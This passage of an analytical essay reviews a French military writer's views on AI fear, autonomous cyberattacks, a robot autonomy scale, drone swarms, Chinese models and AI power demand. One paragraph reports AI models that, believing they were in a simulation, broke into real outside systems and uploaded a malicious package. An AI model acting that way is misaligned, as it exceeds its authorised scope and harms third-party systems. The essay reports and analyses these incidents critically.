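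Others have described similar dangers. *Armes autonomes et combats à haute intensité* (2022), which appeared in the same army series four days after Berthier's essay, identifies unpredictable collective behaviour as the major problem when many unsupervised machines fight. A guest on a podcast by Luisa Rodriguez described a possible tipping point beyond which combat would be too fast for people to respond, and asked how anyone would end a war at that speed.

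Stock exchanges face a similar problem and limit it with automatic trading halts, as Euronext did during the Vinci hoax. An exchange can impose a halt on everyone who trades on it, but nobody has that authority over two hostile armies. Each army could build similar halts into its own systems, though it might hesitate if it suspected that the other had none. The scenario is therefore plausible, but Berthier did not estimate how likely it is.

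### Whether fear of AI is irrational

In the same interview, Berthier called the fear of AI irrational and cited unnamed surveys that ranked France as the most fearful country in the world. He found this lack of confidence worrying at a time when AI was about to have a large effect on the economy.

The two positions are consistent if the irrational fear is the one he had just described from American science fiction films, of a malevolent AI turning on its makers. His own scenario could arise from rules that interact badly, without any malice. *Démythifier l'IA*, a later French army study, similarly aims to dispel apocalyptic visions of AI while considering its military uses.

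However, Berthier did not explain what the pollsters had asked. A student who said she feared AI might have been thinking of a film, of losing her job, or of weapons that escalate a conflict automatically. Berthier himself thought such escalation possible, so "irrational" did not fit all of these fears. He had grounds to say that people often fear the wrong mechanism, but not that they have nothing to fear.

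The same difficulty came up again in 2026, when the Conseil de l'IA et du numérique's *IA & cybersécurité* noted reactions "from panic to denial" to Mythos, an Anthropic model reportedly good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The worry behind the panic, which may have been excessive, was close to one Berthier had raised himself.

### Attacks by autonomous systems

Berthier told the University of Limoges that every computer attack had a group of people with clear resources and motives behind it. He expected machine learning to move human operators further from direct supervision, and saw a risk that autonomous systems would one day produce attacks themselves.

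In an undated interview with Silicon Luxembourg, Berthier said that defenders already used AI to learn how a network normally behaves and reduce millions of events to about a dozen serious warnings. He said attackers had recently begun to put machine learning into malware, which could then choose the right moment to attack and hide its traces, making it harder to work out who was responsible.

Events in 2026 largely confirmed the warning about autonomous attacks. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic examined four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. People had set the attacking task, but nobody had meant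 the models to attack those real systems, so Berthier's rule that a human group with a motive is always behind an attack now needs qualification. The cases give less support to his account of malware that covers its tracks, since Anthropic found no attempt at concealment. The company attributed the incidents to the models discounting evidence that their surroundings were real and pursuing their tasks recklessly.

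### Robots and autonomous weapons

*Le combat haute intensité* begins by trying to make "high-intensity combat" measurable. Berthier takes a cube of battlefield and a period of time, and counts every kind of action inside it, from rifle rounds to cyberattacks. If aᵢ is the number of actions of one kind and pᵢ is a weight for their power, then:

- combat energy E = p₁a₁ + p₂a₂ + … + pₙaₙ
- combat intensity I = E / (volume of the cube × duration)

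A second version divides by ground area instead of volume. Analysts can also calculate separate intensities for artillery, drones or cyber operations to compare their importance in a battle. Berthier hoped that simulations using these measures would help the army check its doctrine for robots.

He proposes two historical battles as test cases but calculates neither. At Gergovia in 52 BC, he counts at least 86,000 fighters in a square 5 km wide, or 3,440 per square kilometre. At Borghetto in 1796, he counts 46,000 soldiers in a square 40 km wide, or about 29 per square kilometre. By this crude measure Gergovia was about 120 times as dense, but most of the difference comes from the choice of square. If all the soldiers at Borghetto fitted into a 5 km square, the density there would be 1,840. The weights are a similar problem, because Berthier gives no method for deciding how many rifle rounds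 equal one cyberattack.

His scale of autonomy, which he credits to the *Revue Défense Nationale* article, is more useful because it separates moving, finding targets and firing, which a single label such as "autonomous" combines.

| Level | What the machine does | Who decides to fire |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Follows remote control | The operator |
| L1 | Copies the operator's movements and aim | The operator, whose shot the machine duplicates |
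| L2 | Chooses a path within a set route and suggests targets | The supervisor |
| L3 | Moves by itself and proposes a target | The supervisor |
| L4 | Moves and selects targets by itself | The machine, but a supervisor can switch it off |
| L5 | Moves and selects targets by itself | The machine, and nobody can switch it off |

Berthier considers L0 to L4 useful. He compares L5 to the Terminator and sees very little operational value in it.

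His case for robots depends heavily on swarms. The computer scientist Craig Reynolds showed in 1986 that simulated animals can flock without a leader if each one keeps a minimum distance from its neighbours, matches their average heading and speed, and moves towards their average position. Drones can use similar rules to spread out over an area or attack from several directions. Berthier cites an American military study from 2018 in which semi-autonomous swarming made attack drones at least 50% more lethal and halved their losses. He also describes a scenario under study by the US Navy, in which 10,000 drones attack an aircraft carrier by air, on the surface and under water.

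Berthier acknowledges that an enemy who works out a swarm's rules can turn them against it. If every drone avoids collisions, a few intruders can herd the whole swarm somewhere else. Similarly, if every drone attacks what looks like the most valuable target, one good decoy can attract them all, so a single targeting error spreads through the group.

Berthier relies on an off switch to keep a human in charge at L4, but he also expects swarm attacks at speeds "incompatible" with human reactions. If the supervisor has no time to use the switch, the machine is close to an L5 weapon. Berthier also suggests that L4 could suit anti-submarine warfare, but there the supervisor may be unable to contact the machine because radio waves barely penetrate seawater.

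The French government uses a different criterion. According to ActuIA, the armed forces ministry condemned weapons that can change their own rules for using lethal force beyond the limits originally set. That definition would cover an L4 weapon that rewrote its rules, even if a supervisor could still switch it off, but not an L5 weapon with fixed rules.

*Armes autonomes et combats à haute intensité* contains the most serious published objection to Berthier's case, although it is not addressed to him. Berthier mostly treats errors in a swarm as something an enemy provokes. The objection is that large numbers of interacting machines can develop harmful collective behaviour without enemy provocation, and that this behaviour can hurt the attacker as well as the target. Autonomous defences add to the danger because the two sides may adapt to each other in ways that neither expects. A swarm that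 behaves well in trials could therefore behave differently against another swarm. The simulations that Berthier recommends would help only if they included realistic enemy algorithms, and he accepts that a defender initially knows nothing about an attacker's algorithms.

Two other objections concern the purpose of autonomy. *Ethique et autonomie* argues for keeping a human in the process because of responsibility and international humanitarian law, neither of which Berthier's 2022 essay discusses. *Deus ex machina*, a study from the French international relations institute Ifri, argues that autonomy will not solve all the problems of armies that have shrunk and societies that tolerate fewer casualties. Berthier does not promise that it will, but in his essay he writes much more about what swarms can do than about when a commander should use them.

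The war in Ukraine has since settled part of the question. In 2021, the robotics professor David Filliat said in Polytechnique Insights' *Killer robots* that full autonomy on the battlefield was out of reach for the moment. The French Sénat later reported that battlefield robotisation was a reality and that AI was greatly shortening decision times. De Roucy-Rochegonde (2026), in *L'Intelligence artificielle change-t-elle la nature de la guerre ?*, describes how robots alone captured a position in Ukraine, as well as reported deaths from fully autonomous systems. The French army expects its first robotic unit from summer 2027, under a project called Pendragon.

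Berthier was right about the spread of robots, but his dismissal of L5 weapons now looks too confident. His own essay contains a reason armies might want them. An enemy can attack the link between a drone and its pilot, and a weapon that needs no link is not vulnerable to that attack.

### Kimi K3 and the energy needs of AI

Berthier and Benoît Grunemwald, a cybersecurity specialist at the software company ESET, are both credited on an Atlantico article about Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. The headline is a question about whether Chinese AI has caught up with the Americans, so it is not evidence of either man's opinion.

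The answer in July 2026 depended on the measure. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 had beaten Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in tests of front-end coding (building the visible part of websites and apps). But Moonshot accepted that K3 was still behind those two models, according to Begeek's *Moonshot AI fait trembler la Silicon Valley avec Kimi K3* (2026). Moonshot also had limited computing power. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* reported that the company stopped taking new subscriptions three days after the launch because it could not meet demand.

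The successor, China's K3.1 Pro, came fourth in an October ranking by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, ahead of every ChatGPT and Gemini model, according to Rakt (2026) in *La Chine vient de dépasser ChatGPT*. By the end of that month, the firm had put Google's new Gemini 4 Carbon first (*Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, October 2026).

The energy article credits both Berthier and Damien Ernst, an electricity specialist at the University of Liège. Its headline claims that France is heading for a precipice it could still avoid. Editors usually write headlines, and Ernst is the more likely source for any technical argument about power supply, so attributing the "precipice" to Berthier alone would be risky.

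French commentators disagree about what the danger is in powering AI. Arthur Mensch, co-founder of the AI company Mistral, says France generates enough power but the grid cannot deliver it where AI needs it, according to Journal du Net's *IA : la bataille de la souveraineté se jouera-t-elle d'abord sur l'électricité ?* (2026). The Shift Project, a think tank on energy and climate, warns that data centres are reserving capacity that factories need to replace fossil fuels, according to LeMagIT's *Datacenters IA en France* (2026), published on 30 November. Five days later, the think tank's founder, Jean-Marc Jancovici, argued in RTL's *Il n'y a pas de place pour développer l'IA* (2026) that power from France's planned new reactors should not go to data centres. Because of his link to the Shift Project, these two warnings do not count as independent support.

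The remedy depends on which of them is right. New reactors would do little for a data centre waiting for a grid connection. Even with new power lines, someone would still have to decide whether the data centre or a steelworks should get the electricity.
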